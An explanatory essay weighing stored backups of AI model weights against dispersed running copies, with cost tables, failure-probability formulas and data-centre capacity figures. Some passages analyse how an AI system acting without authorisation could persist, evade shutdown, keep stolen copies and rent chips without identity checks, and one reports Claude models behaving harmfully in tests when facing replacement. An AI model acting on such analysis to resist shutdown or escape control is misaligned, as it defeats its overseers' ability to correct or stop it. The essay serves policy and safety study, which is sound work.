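# Stored copies or running copies: can backups of an AI model's weights replace spreading its active instances?

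## Why an AI system might spread out or stay together

A trained AI model is stored as a computer file. Its owner can protect it from loss by copying the file to many places or by running the model in many places at once. Stored copies preserve the file, while dispersed running copies keep the model working even if some of them fail. Running the model costs a great deal more than copying it. Whether backups can replace dispersed running copies matters to companies that sell AI services, governments that treat AI as a strategic asset, and researchers who study how an AI system might persist outside human control.

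### Weights, running copies, clusters and state

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also counts as model weights the checkpoints that developers save partway through training and the weights of fine-tuned models, which have had further training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte (TB). Closed models have been of similar size for some time. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, written when Anthropic had about 300 employees, describes the weights of its model Claude as a terabyte-sized file.

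Model weights stored on a disk or tape compute nothing. They become a running copy, or instance, when someone loads them onto working chips and gives them input. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes storage, which holds "data at rest", from computing power, which handles "data in use". A running copy also accumulates state, meaning things the original file lacks, such as notes, the working context of unfinished tasks, later training and access to accounts. Two running copies with identical weights begin to differ in state as soon as they take on different jobs.

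A model whose weights take up 1 TB might run as several thousand cooperating copies. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), but by Barnett's account a few are enough to run it. If each running copy fills one server of eight chips, 4,000 copies need 32,000 chips. At four servers to a cabinet, the standard arrangement according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), they fill 1,000 cabinets. Housed in one place and joined by a fast network, these chips would form a cluster that is modest by current standards. According to the same article, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. All 4,000 running copies have the same weights, though, so a single stored 1 TB file is enough to load every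 one of them.

An owner would want thousands of copies because they do more work than one. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with abilities as broad as a person's), predicts strong incentives to copy a single trained system many times. It adds that copies will produce new knowledge more efficiently if they are in contact with one another.

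### The dilemma

Communication is easiest over short distances. Within one running copy of the imagined system, each of the eight chips holds about an eighth of the weights, and the copy produces no output until all eight have contributed. This work is tightly coupled, meaning that its parts must exchange data at every small step. Training a large model is also tightly coupled, on a far larger scale. Magzimof, writing on a personal website, describes tens of thousands of GPUs working in lockstep over high-speed copper links that reach only a couple of metres. Separate running copies depend less on the network. If they divide a project and report back now and then, their work is loosely coupled, and each can run for seconds or longer between messages. Distance slows both kinds of work, but it slows tightly coupled work far more.

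If an AI system runs in one place, a single fire, strike, power cut or legal order can stop all of it. Large AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed locations with known addresses, as Help Net Security points out, so adversaries and authorities can easily find them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, and much harder to shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers and other machines.

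Spreading an AI system across several sites makes it much less likely to lose all its running copies at once, but does not reduce the average number it loses. Suppose each site has a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed in a given year, independently of the others. A system running 4,000 copies on one site then has a 1 in 100 chance of losing them all. If the copies are divided equally among three sites, that chance falls to one in a million. The system still loses an average of 40 copies a year, and the chance of losing at least one site rises to almost 3 in 100.

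The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that failures are independent. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) calls the first deliberate wartime attack by a country on commercial data centres. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networking, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and a zone in Bahrain suffered a prolonged power outage. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that the simultaneous loss broke standard recovery plans, which relied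 on neighbouring zones to back each other up. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* is more optimistic, finding that the systems that kept running were the best distributed rather than the most heavily fortified.

Both readings are right once distance is taken into account. The same drones could reach multiple zones within a region but not regions farther away, and Amazon advised its customers in the Middle East to move their applications to other regions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables many copies together. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that one event reaches all three sites in the example, the chance of total loss rises from one in a million to about 1 in 1,000, and adding a fourth site within range of the same event barely helps. Sites therefore have to be far enough apart that one event does not reach them all, but data takes longer to travel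 between distant sites.

Expense and upkeep are also reasons not to spread out. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* quotes Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, who thinks many small data centres with randomly distributed backups would be more resilient than a few giant ones. But they would also be harder to build, more expensive to maintain and less effective, because someone must keep the data current in many places.

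### Is a population harder to kill than an individual?

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to multiply. A population of copies is much harder to wipe out than a single agent, which one misfortune can destroy, and the copies can try different strategies.

One reply to this is that the system's survival depends little on the number of agents. A single program could run across millions of computers and keep its important data on several hard drives. If half the computers switched off, this one agent would run more slowly but would not be in much danger.

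The reply distinguishes the number of agents from the number of machines they occupy, which the original claim conflates, but whether it holds depends on how the work is divided. If the imagined system loses 2,000 of its 4,000 running copies, it does about half as much work and otherwise continues as before. But if one copy loses four of its eight chips, that copy stops altogether, because half its weights are no longer loaded. The reply also assumes that only some of the machines fail, and a cluster in one building may well fail all at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers how such a system could be stopped, and says that switching off one instance ends the wider activity only if the other components depend on it or can also be interrupted. The paper does not treat a distributed system as uncontrollable, since isolation boundaries, monitoring and coordinated shutdown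 procedures can still work.

### The proposed escape, and what "survive" means

One possible way out is to keep the running copies in one cluster, where they work together fastest, and scatter only stored copies, like those on the several hard drives. The stored copies exchange no data, so distance doesn't slow them down, and storing a terabyte on disk costs almost nothing compared with 32,000 chips. Mayer-Schönberger's worry about keeping many sites current still applies to the state, which changes all the time, but much less to the weights, which stay the same after training unless someone trains the model further.

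Backing up model weights is ordinary practice. Guidance from RAND, an American research institute, includes the instruction "Regularly back up model weights and store them in secure locations." Even without deliberate backups, training leaves copies behind. Barnett notes that developers normally train frontier models with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints, so he considers verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem.

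Whether the escape works depends on what has to survive, and the word can mean at least three things:

- The file still exists. One intact, readable copy of the weights is enough.
- The system can be started again. This takes the file together with working chips, electricity and someone able and willing to load it.
- The system never stops. Some part of it must already be running elsewhere when the main site fails, with its state up to date.

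A fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 shows that backups can preserve data without keeping services running. It destroyed 96 government systems. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of protection that the site could have had: a standby server, which takes over at once, and replicated data, which allows a slower recovery. Only 28 of the site's 647 systems had a standby server, and none of those 28 was among the 96 that burned. One of the lost systems, a shared drive with the work files of some 191,000 civil servants, had no outside backup. The other 95 had backup data in some form, according to a ministry source in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, but public services could not switch over in real time. The figure of 95 is uncertain, because Asia Business Daily found cases of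 data loss that were hard to reconcile with official statements about daily backups.

How much of the system can be started again depends on how many chips are available. A few chips are enough to run one copy of the imagined system, but restoring the whole system takes 32,000. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that, for open models in general, having the weights is not the same as having the capability, because running a model at scale takes specialised chips, usually in centralised clusters, which most actors cannot afford.

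### Three actors with the same choice

A company that sells an AI service wants it to stay available. The main dangers are fires, faults and power cuts, and occasionally drones. Slater-Robins (2026) writes in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that firms that have built AI into their operations face challenges that go "far beyond traditional IT backups", so a company has more to restore than a file. But because it has engineers who want the system back and can lawfully buy or rent other chips, it needs only time and money to turn an existing file into a working system.

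A state may want to protect an AI programme from a rival's sabotage. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls data centres strategic assets and increasingly lucrative targets for espionage, cyberattack, sabotage and kinetic warfare. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns defence planners of the danger if a large share of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen very large sites. Like the company, the state has trusted staff and lawful hardware, but its opponent chooses targets deliberately and may attack the hardware. Help Net Security also points out that a foreign supplier can cut off a country that cannot make its own chips. A backup in a vault would survive, but it would be of little use without hardware to run it.

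The hardest case is an AI system that acts without authorisation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in defining loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a smarter-than-human AI could have code running elsewhere before its operators noticed an escape attempt. This is a prediction about future systems, and the page accepts that today's systems run in corporate data centres.

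Such a system may have no trusted staff and no lawful claim on any chip, and the people who control the data centres want it to stay off. A stored copy cannot load itself, so it may sit unused for decades unless a running copy or a sympathetic person remains to start it. In his plan for responders, Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes an AI system's survival from its ability to operate. He lists data centres, networks and power among the things it needs to operate, and he accepts that it may survive in a contained state for a while, provided that responders remove its capacity to operate freely before recovery begins.

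### Four views

Few published works pose the question whole, but works on its parts support four different answers.

- Scattered stored copies make it unnecessary to spread out the running ones, because the weights are cheap to keep in many places and any surviving file can restore the model.
- Hardware and running copies are what must survive, because a file does nothing without chips, power and someone to load it.
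- Running copies can themselves be spread out at little cost, because much of their joint work tolerates delay.
- Everything depends on how fast the system restarts, because a backup that is working again within minutes comes close to uninterrupted service and one that takes months does not.

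## The case that stored copies make spreading out unnecessary

The first of the four views depends on the weights being cheap to store, exact when copied and hard to eradicate, since the owner can restore the model from any copy an attacker misses. If the main cluster burns down and other chips are available, the owner can load a stored copy onto them.

### What 100 sites cost

Keeping a copy of a 1 TB model at each of 100 sites would have cost about $1,860 a month in mid-2026 using standard cloud storage. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists a price of about 2 cents per gibibyte a month, with some variation by location, so each copy (about 931 GiB) cost a little under $19 a month. Archive storage, which is meant for rarely read data, would cut the total to about $112 a month, but the customer must pay for at least a year, plus about $47 each time a copy is read back. Backblaze, a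 smaller company, advertises ordinary storage at $6.95 per TB a month on its sales page, *Astonishingly Easy Cloud Storage, Built for Business*.

A running copy needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. A machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,440 GB of chip memory, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division. That is 27% more than a machine with eight of the older H200 chips. Either machine can hold a 1 TB model, although the H200 machine has little memory left for running the model. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists hourly rates from July 2026 of $47.76 to reserve eight H200 chips and $98.84 to reserve eight B200 chips in most locations. Over a month of 730 hours, the costs compare as follows.

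| What the owner keeps at each of 100 sites | Total cost per month | Compared with standard storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB in archive storage | $112 | 0.06 times |
| 1 TB in budget storage | $695 | 0.4 times |
| 1 TB in standard storage | $1,860 | 1 |
| One running copy on eight H200 chips | $3.5 million | 1,900 times |
| One running copy on eight B200 chips | $7.2 million | 3,900 times |

Cheaper chips narrow the cost gap between running copies and storing them, but the gap remains large. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks the posted prices of 75 providers and gives a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of chips. The median is $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, a group that includes the H200. At that price, 800 chips cost about $934,000 a month, or about 500 times the bill for standard storage. The $1.60 median is probably too low for this purpose,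 because the group also includes chips with much less memory.

Chips have also been getting more expensive. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported that AWS raised its reservation prices by about 20% on 1 July 2026, the second increase of the year. Reserving a machine with eight H100 chips in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 and $41.53 by the summer of 2026. Sarı's median for the newest generation has more than doubled from $2.12 in October 2024, though the chips listed vary from month to month.

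The example assumes a 1 TB file, but the developers of closed frontier models do not publish the sizes of their current models. A larger model would leave the ratio of running cost to storage cost roughly unchanged, because a model ten times as large needs ten times the storage and at least ten times the chip memory. For the largest open models, the ratio is higher. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They do not fit in the memory of the eight-B200 machine, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run them (iGeeksBlog, *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*). The nearest unit that AWS rents out has 72 chips and costs $762 an hour. Renting one at each of 100 sites would cost about $56 million a month, roughly 19,000 times the $2,900 or so needed to store the file at all of them.

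Anthropic's experience is consistent with these prices. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls preserving its models' weights "small and low-cost", and explains that the company retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number.

The comparison is fair, however, only for spare running copies kept purely as insurance. A company that needs all 4,000 running copies of the system imagined earlier must pay for 32,000 chips wherever it puts them, about $290 million a month at the B200 rate. Dividing the copies among several sites would slow their cooperation and require the upkeep of more buildings, and neither drawback has a list price. The price gap is therefore a good reason not to buy idle chips as a backup, but a much weaker reason to put all the busy ones in the same place.

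### Copying and checking the file

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second moves it in about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours at that speed. At 100 gigabits per second, the speed at which AWS connects its eight-B200 machine to networked disks, 1 TB takes 80 seconds. These are minimum times, since real connections seldom run at full speed.

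If each site passes the file on once it has it, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours over the slower line and passes 100 in less than 16 hours. Sending 100 copies one after another over the same line would take just over nine days. Google Cloud charges 2 to 14 cents per gibibyte to move data between its regions, so each copy costs $19 to $130 to deliver. Even at the top rate, supplying all 100 sites costs about $13,000, which the owner pays once for each version of the model.

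The copies are exact, however many times they have been copied. An owner can confirm this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that will almost certainly change if a single bit does. At the price listed in AWS's *Amazon S3*, checking 1 TB this way costs a little under $4. If one copy fails the check, the owner can replace it from any other. A restored model has exactly the weights it had before, but the file doesn't include anything the running copies had accumulated since they started.

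### How many copies are enough

A few copies are enough to make total loss very unlikely, provided that they fail independently. If each copy has a probability *q* of failing over some period, the chance that all *n* copies fail is *q*ⁿ. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that 20 copies all fail is only about one in a million (0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095). Keeping 20 copies of a 1 TB file in standard storage costs about $370 a month.

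The formula is different if a single event can destroy all the copies. Call the probability of such a common cause *c*. Either it happens, and every copy is lost, or it does not, with probability 1 − *c*, and the copies are lost only if they all fail separately. The total chance of losing everything is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the owner adds copies, but the first does not change. The table shows the result when *q* is 50% and *c* is 1%.

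| Number of copies | Chance of losing all, with no common cause | Chance of losing all, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1% |

Beyond about ten copies, adding more that share the same common cause of loss gives almost no extra protection. It is more effective to make that cause rarer or to arrange the copies so that no single cause reaches them all. Suppose the owner divides 20 copies into two groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a common cause, independent of the other group's. Each group then has a 1.1% chance of total loss, and the chance of losing both is about 1 in 8,000. If all 20 copies were in a single group, the chance of total loss would be about 1 in 100, so dividing them cuts the risk roughly eightyfold.

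### What can destroy every copy at once

Distance protects both running and stored copies against common causes of failure such as drones and power cuts. But it doesn't protect stored copies against some other common causes of failure.

One is a lost decryption key. A careful owner encrypts the stored copies so that a thief cannot use them, but if they all need the same key, losing it makes them all unreadable at once. The owner can keep several copies of the key, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to find it. The owner can instead use different keys for different groups of stored copies, as in the calculation above, so that losing one key makes only one group unreadable.

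A second problem is a corrupted original. If the file was already damaged when the owner copied it, every copy has the same damage. A checksum calculated after the damage occurred will not reveal it, since it only shows that the file has not changed since then. Nor will it reveal that an intact file is the wrong version, or that someone tampered with the model during training. To find out whether the original works, the owner has to load it and test its answers.

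The third is an unreadable format. Weights are useful only with software that can interpret them and run on the chips available at the time. If that software is lost or no longer runs, even perfect copies at 100 sites are useless. Formats become unreadable slowly, so this matters little to a company that expects to restart within a week, but a great deal to anyone relying on a file that might sit in a vault for decades.

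All three are failures of organisation, and their likelihood is hard to estimate. The 1% figure for a common cause is an illustration, but an owner who has never tried to restore a backup has little basis for believing that the true figure is lower. Keeping every copy with one provider is also a risk. Google Cloud's price list covers 45 regions, so a customer could store the file on several continents through a single account, but a problem with that account could cut off access to every copy. Using several companies costs little more and removes that common cause.

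### Whether anyone can confirm that a model is gone

The best support for the idea that weights are hard to eradicate comes from Barnett, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI development. He considers a case in which a developer has already trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe. In his view, deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even if every copy were gone, it could be infeasible to prove this to other states.

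The file of weights is small and easy to copy, and ordinary training already leaves many copies behind. Even tamper-proof records of the training would not prove that every copy had been deleted, because someone might still extract the weights from the hardware. Barnett adds that the developer, who is responsible for the deletion, could do this much more easily than an outsider.

He thinks that if a developer creates such a model, the response should at least include monitoring what the developer runs on its chips and continued surveillance in case the weights get out. Even this might fail, because a copy could have gotten out before the surveillance began. He considers the development of such a model almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of AI chips only difficult to recover from. He concludes that it is far easier never to train the model.

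This is strong evidence that an attacker could not be sure of having destroyed a model, but weaker evidence that the model would survive. A government could delete every copy without being able to prove it, and nothing would be left to restore. Training produces many copies, but most are likely to sit in the same data centre and belong to the same company, so they share a building, administrators and a legal system. In the formula, *n* is large but so is *c*. Many of the copies are also checkpoints from partway through training, which would restore a less capable model than the finished one.

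Published weights are hard to lose entirely because many people can save their own copies. Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, lists Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter models under Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), with the figures 220,000 and 96,300 beside two of them. These appear to be download counts. Some downloads may be incomplete, and many people will have deleted theirs. But suppose that only 1,000 people ever saved the full file, and that each has a 99% chance of having since deleted it. If they act independently, the chance that no copy remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Few events could make them all lose their copies, because they have different disks, employers and governments, and they need no secret key to read a public file.

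Barnett regards a limited release as an intermediate case. If a developer shares the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

### A company that stores models without running them

Anthropic, for example, treats storing a model's weights separately from keeping the model running. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it uses significantly internally from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists, because it wants to be able to make past models available again. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to store a report of the interview alongside the weights.

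In its announcement, Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models, and disaster recovery is not one of them. Some users prefer older models, and researchers want to compare them with newer ones. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved harmfully when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to do this if retirement is less threatening to them. Storing weights would help with this only if a model regards its stored weights as a kind of survival, and the announcement includes no test of whether any model does.

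The commitment shows that a company can store a model without keeping it in service, and that Anthropic does not consider the two equivalent. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through the full process, but kept it running for paying subscribers and for developers who ask for access. A stored copy was evidently not a substitute for people who wanted to keep using the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company would ideally keep every model available indefinitely, but is not committing to this because of the cost.

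Anthropic has not specified how many copies it will keep or where, and the promise has an obvious common cause of failure, since it lasts only as long as the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but notes that it may tie the models' fate to Anthropic's. He suggests a further commitment that someone else would take over the weights if the company could no longer keep them and it was not yet safe to release them. This would reduce *c*, whereas keeping more copies in Anthropic's own accounts would not.

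Restarting old models from time to time would also help guard against unreadable formats. In the discussion under *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggests doing this, mainly for the models' own sake. A second reader expects it to cost nearly as much as running them continuously, but most of that expense comes from serving millions of users. An occasional restart should need very little computing, unless the old software that the model depends on is hard to install. At the prices above, an eight-B200 machine costs about $2,400 for a day and about $72,000 for a month. If the software does turn out to be hard to install, the owner finds out while there is still time to fix the problem. Regular restarts would also catch a corrupted original or a missing key.

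### Whether a dangerous model's weights should be kept

The argument so far has assumed that survival is desirable. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that the case for Anthropic's policy is considerable, but argues that the policy goes wrong for the models that matter most. He considers developers' pre-release tests for dangerous abilities unreliable, partly because a capable model could hide what it can do. Users have also kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. He therefore imagines Anthropic discovering that a model it has already released is extremely dangerous, for example because it can improve itself or help build biological weapons.

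Anthropic would then have to shut the model down quickly. Häggström thinks that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could get them out. In that situation, he thinks Anthropic should break its promise to keep them. Since he finds the situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise. He also rejects preserving weights to make models less likely to resist shutdown. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have built and deployed it.

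A reader replies in the comments that the developer could keep such a model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection. There, safety researchers could study how and why it became dangerous, and the developer could set a date for permanent deletion so that the risk of theft would eventually end.

The reply answers part of the objection, since isolation makes both theft and escape much harder, but it gives up what made stored copies so resilient. If thieves have a probability *t* of getting into any one site in a year, and the sites are independent, the chance that they get into at least one of *n* sites is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ. With *t* at 1%, the chance is 1% for a single vault, 18% for 20 sites and 63% for 100. Adding copies therefore makes theft more likely, even as it reduces the risk of losing them all. A company or state that fears both will want a handful of well-guarded copies,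 far fewer than it could afford, and will accept a somewhat higher risk of losing them all. An AI system acting without authorisation has no such reason to limit the number, because a copy survives even if it is stolen.

Barnett's problem applies to the deletion date. The date would end the risk only if the developer could account for all the checkpoints and other copies it had made earlier. Witnesses can easily confirm that one drive in one vault was destroyed, but that doesn't show whether other copies still exist.

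## The case that hardware and running copies are what must survive

The price gap between storing a model and running it is also an argument against relying on backups, since a backup protects the cheapest and least scarce part of the system. Chips, electricity and skilled operators can take months or years to replace, and stored files don't protect them. An attacker therefore has little reason to look for copies of the weights, especially since nobody could confirm that the last one was gone. Destroying the machines, cutting off their power or barring the owner from using them stops the system just as well until the owner finds other machines.

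### Two thresholds

Starting one copy of a model takes far less hardware than restoring the model to its former scale. Suppose a system runs on 5,000 machines, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and each holding one copy. A fire destroys all the machines, and the owner loads a stored copy onto five machines elsewhere. The owner still has all the weights but can run only five copies at once, 0.1% of the original capacity.

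| | After the restart | Before the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5 | 5,000 |
| Chips | 40 | 40,000 |
| Rent per month, at AWS's July 2026 rate | $361,000 | $361 million |
| Electricity for the computers | about 86 kilowatts | about 86 megawatts |
| Time to do what the original system did in a day | 1,000 days | 1 day |

The electricity figures assume the same power per unit of computing as at Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The last row assumes the work divides evenly among the copies.

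Each restarted copy is as fast and capable as before, and the owner has lost only the ability to run thousands of them in parallel. A research group with a few hard questions for the model would hardly notice, but a company serving the public would have to turn away 999 of every 1,000 customers.

Training a successor takes far more hardware than restarting the existing model. Barnett gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training a frontier model, which is 250 or 2,500 times the 40 chips that the owner in the example has. He allows an exception for a model that could automate AI research, which might find better methods just by running, without a large training cluster.

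Barnett's plan for restraining AI depends on the difference between training a model and running one. Governments would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and ban the largest training runs, but people could still run existing models. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to find and monitor small clusters that could run it, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. His analysis supports the hardware view for large-scale work, but implies that controlling hardware is an unreliable way to keep a stored model from running again.

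### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other public evidence. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed at the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. A B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the 5,000-machine system has the computing power of about 101,000 H100s. That would have matched the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024. Four sites ranked in the top five for both computing power and electrical power in November 2026, and each could hold several such systems.

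| Site | Owner | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100 equivalents | Whole 5,000-machine systems it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 11 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 10 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 7 |

These are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

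The five sites with the most power account for about a quarter of the 15.1 gigawatts at the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, when it had 86 sites. Smaller data centres are harder to find, and together they can add up to a significant amount. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, implies a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 at its present size would have been only 5% of that.

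Ownership of AI computing is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A missile that destroyed the largest site would remove a small part of the world's computing, but if these five companies refused to serve a customer, that customer could not use most of it. Keeping stored copies in many places does not protect against such a refusal.

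A company in good standing could look for computing in many places. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. The 5,000-machine system needs about 0.5% of the world's stock. But other customers already use most of those chips, so the company would have to outbid them or wait for their contracts to end.

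States differ widely in how much hardware they could rebuild on. As of May 2025, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was located in the United States and 15% in China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is equivalent to 78,000 H100s, or about three-quarters of the system in the example. A state with only a handful of such sites has far fewer places to rebuild than the United States, however many copies of the weights it has stored.

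### How long a lost cluster takes to replace

If the building survives with its power and cooling, the owner mainly needs new chips. Epoch AI notes that installing them and bringing them into operation can take weeks or months after delivery. It estimates that one site, Colossus 2, went from no working chips on 8 September 2025 to the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by 19 October. Another, Abilene, went from none in late June 2025 to about 130,000 in late September. Either amount would more than replace the 5,000-machine system. But these were planned openings, and the builders must have ordered the chips and arranged the power well beforehand, while the owner of a burnt-out cluster would still have to order the chips.

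If nothing survives, the owner has to rebuild or move into someone else's data center. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch's data. Colossus 2 and Abilene each took about 16 months to go from Epoch's first reading of zero to about a million H100 equivalents. Some sites take longer to get any chips running. Meta's Hyperion first appears in Epoch's table in December 2024, with a projection that it would still have no working chips in December 2026.

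The owner also falls behind while rebuilding. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it grows almost fivefold over 16 months. A system that was as large as any in the world when it burned down would, once rebuilt, be about a fifth the size of the new leader. An owner who had only the five restarted machines would need almost ten doublings to get back to 5,000, which would take nearly six years even at the record-holders' pace.

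Shortages could make any of these times longer. AWS raised its prices for reserving AI chips twice in 2026, which suggests they are in short supply. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the world's supply as dependent on a single foundry in Taiwan, although TSMC also began operating in the United States in 2025. A war or earthquake in Taiwan would leave existing clusters elsewhere running, but anyone who lost a cluster afterwards might be unable to replace it at any price. Such an event would be a common cause in the earlier formula, because it would affect every owner's recovery at once.

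The tightest limit on China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. A Chinese owner limited to domestic chips would have to compete for that small supply.

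The need for power limits where an owner can rebuild. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50% to the computers' electricity use, so the 5,000-machine system needs a connection of roughly 103 to 129 megawatts. Even a site with less than 50 megawatts uses as much as a small city such as Albany, New York. Many new sites in the United States are near major power infrastructure for this reason, and an owner looking for a replacement would compete for the same locations.

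A reserve of spare chips would shorten the wait, provided the owner stored it away from the cluster. Barnett expects that some states might stockpile chips if they thought a global ban on advanced AI was coming. Such a reserve is the closest equivalent to a backup for hardware, but it is expensive. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI examined, about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, were worth $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 each. At that price, 40,000 spare chips would cost about $1.25 billion, not including a building to house them.

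### Whether access to chips can be closed off

An owner can buy or rent replacement chips only from suppliers who are willing and allowed to provide them. A company rarely has trouble finding such suppliers, but a state under export controls often does, and an AI system acting without authorisation would have no lawful claim on any chips.

Participants in a 2024 online exchange disagreed about whether anyone could keep such a system from getting computing power. One side accepted that it would be hard to stop the system from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing. They argued that the more copies it ran, the easier it would be to detect and shut down. The other side replied that many suppliers around the world sold or rented ordinary eight-chip machines, and some barely checked their customers' identities, so governments would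 have to police small rentals everywhere to cut off access. One participant said they had rented three such machines the week before without an identity check.

The disagreement was mostly about the restart threshold. The participant most sceptical of enforcement thought that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite tough, but did not claim that a rogue system could get 5% of the world's chips, and accepted that the world could shut it out of most of the supply. But 5% is a very loose limit. It would be about 1.1 million H100 equivalents of the stock at the end of 2025, as much as Colossus 2 and about ten times the 5,000-machine system. The two sides could agree on that limit and still disagree about whether a system that had lost such a cluster could ever rebuild it.

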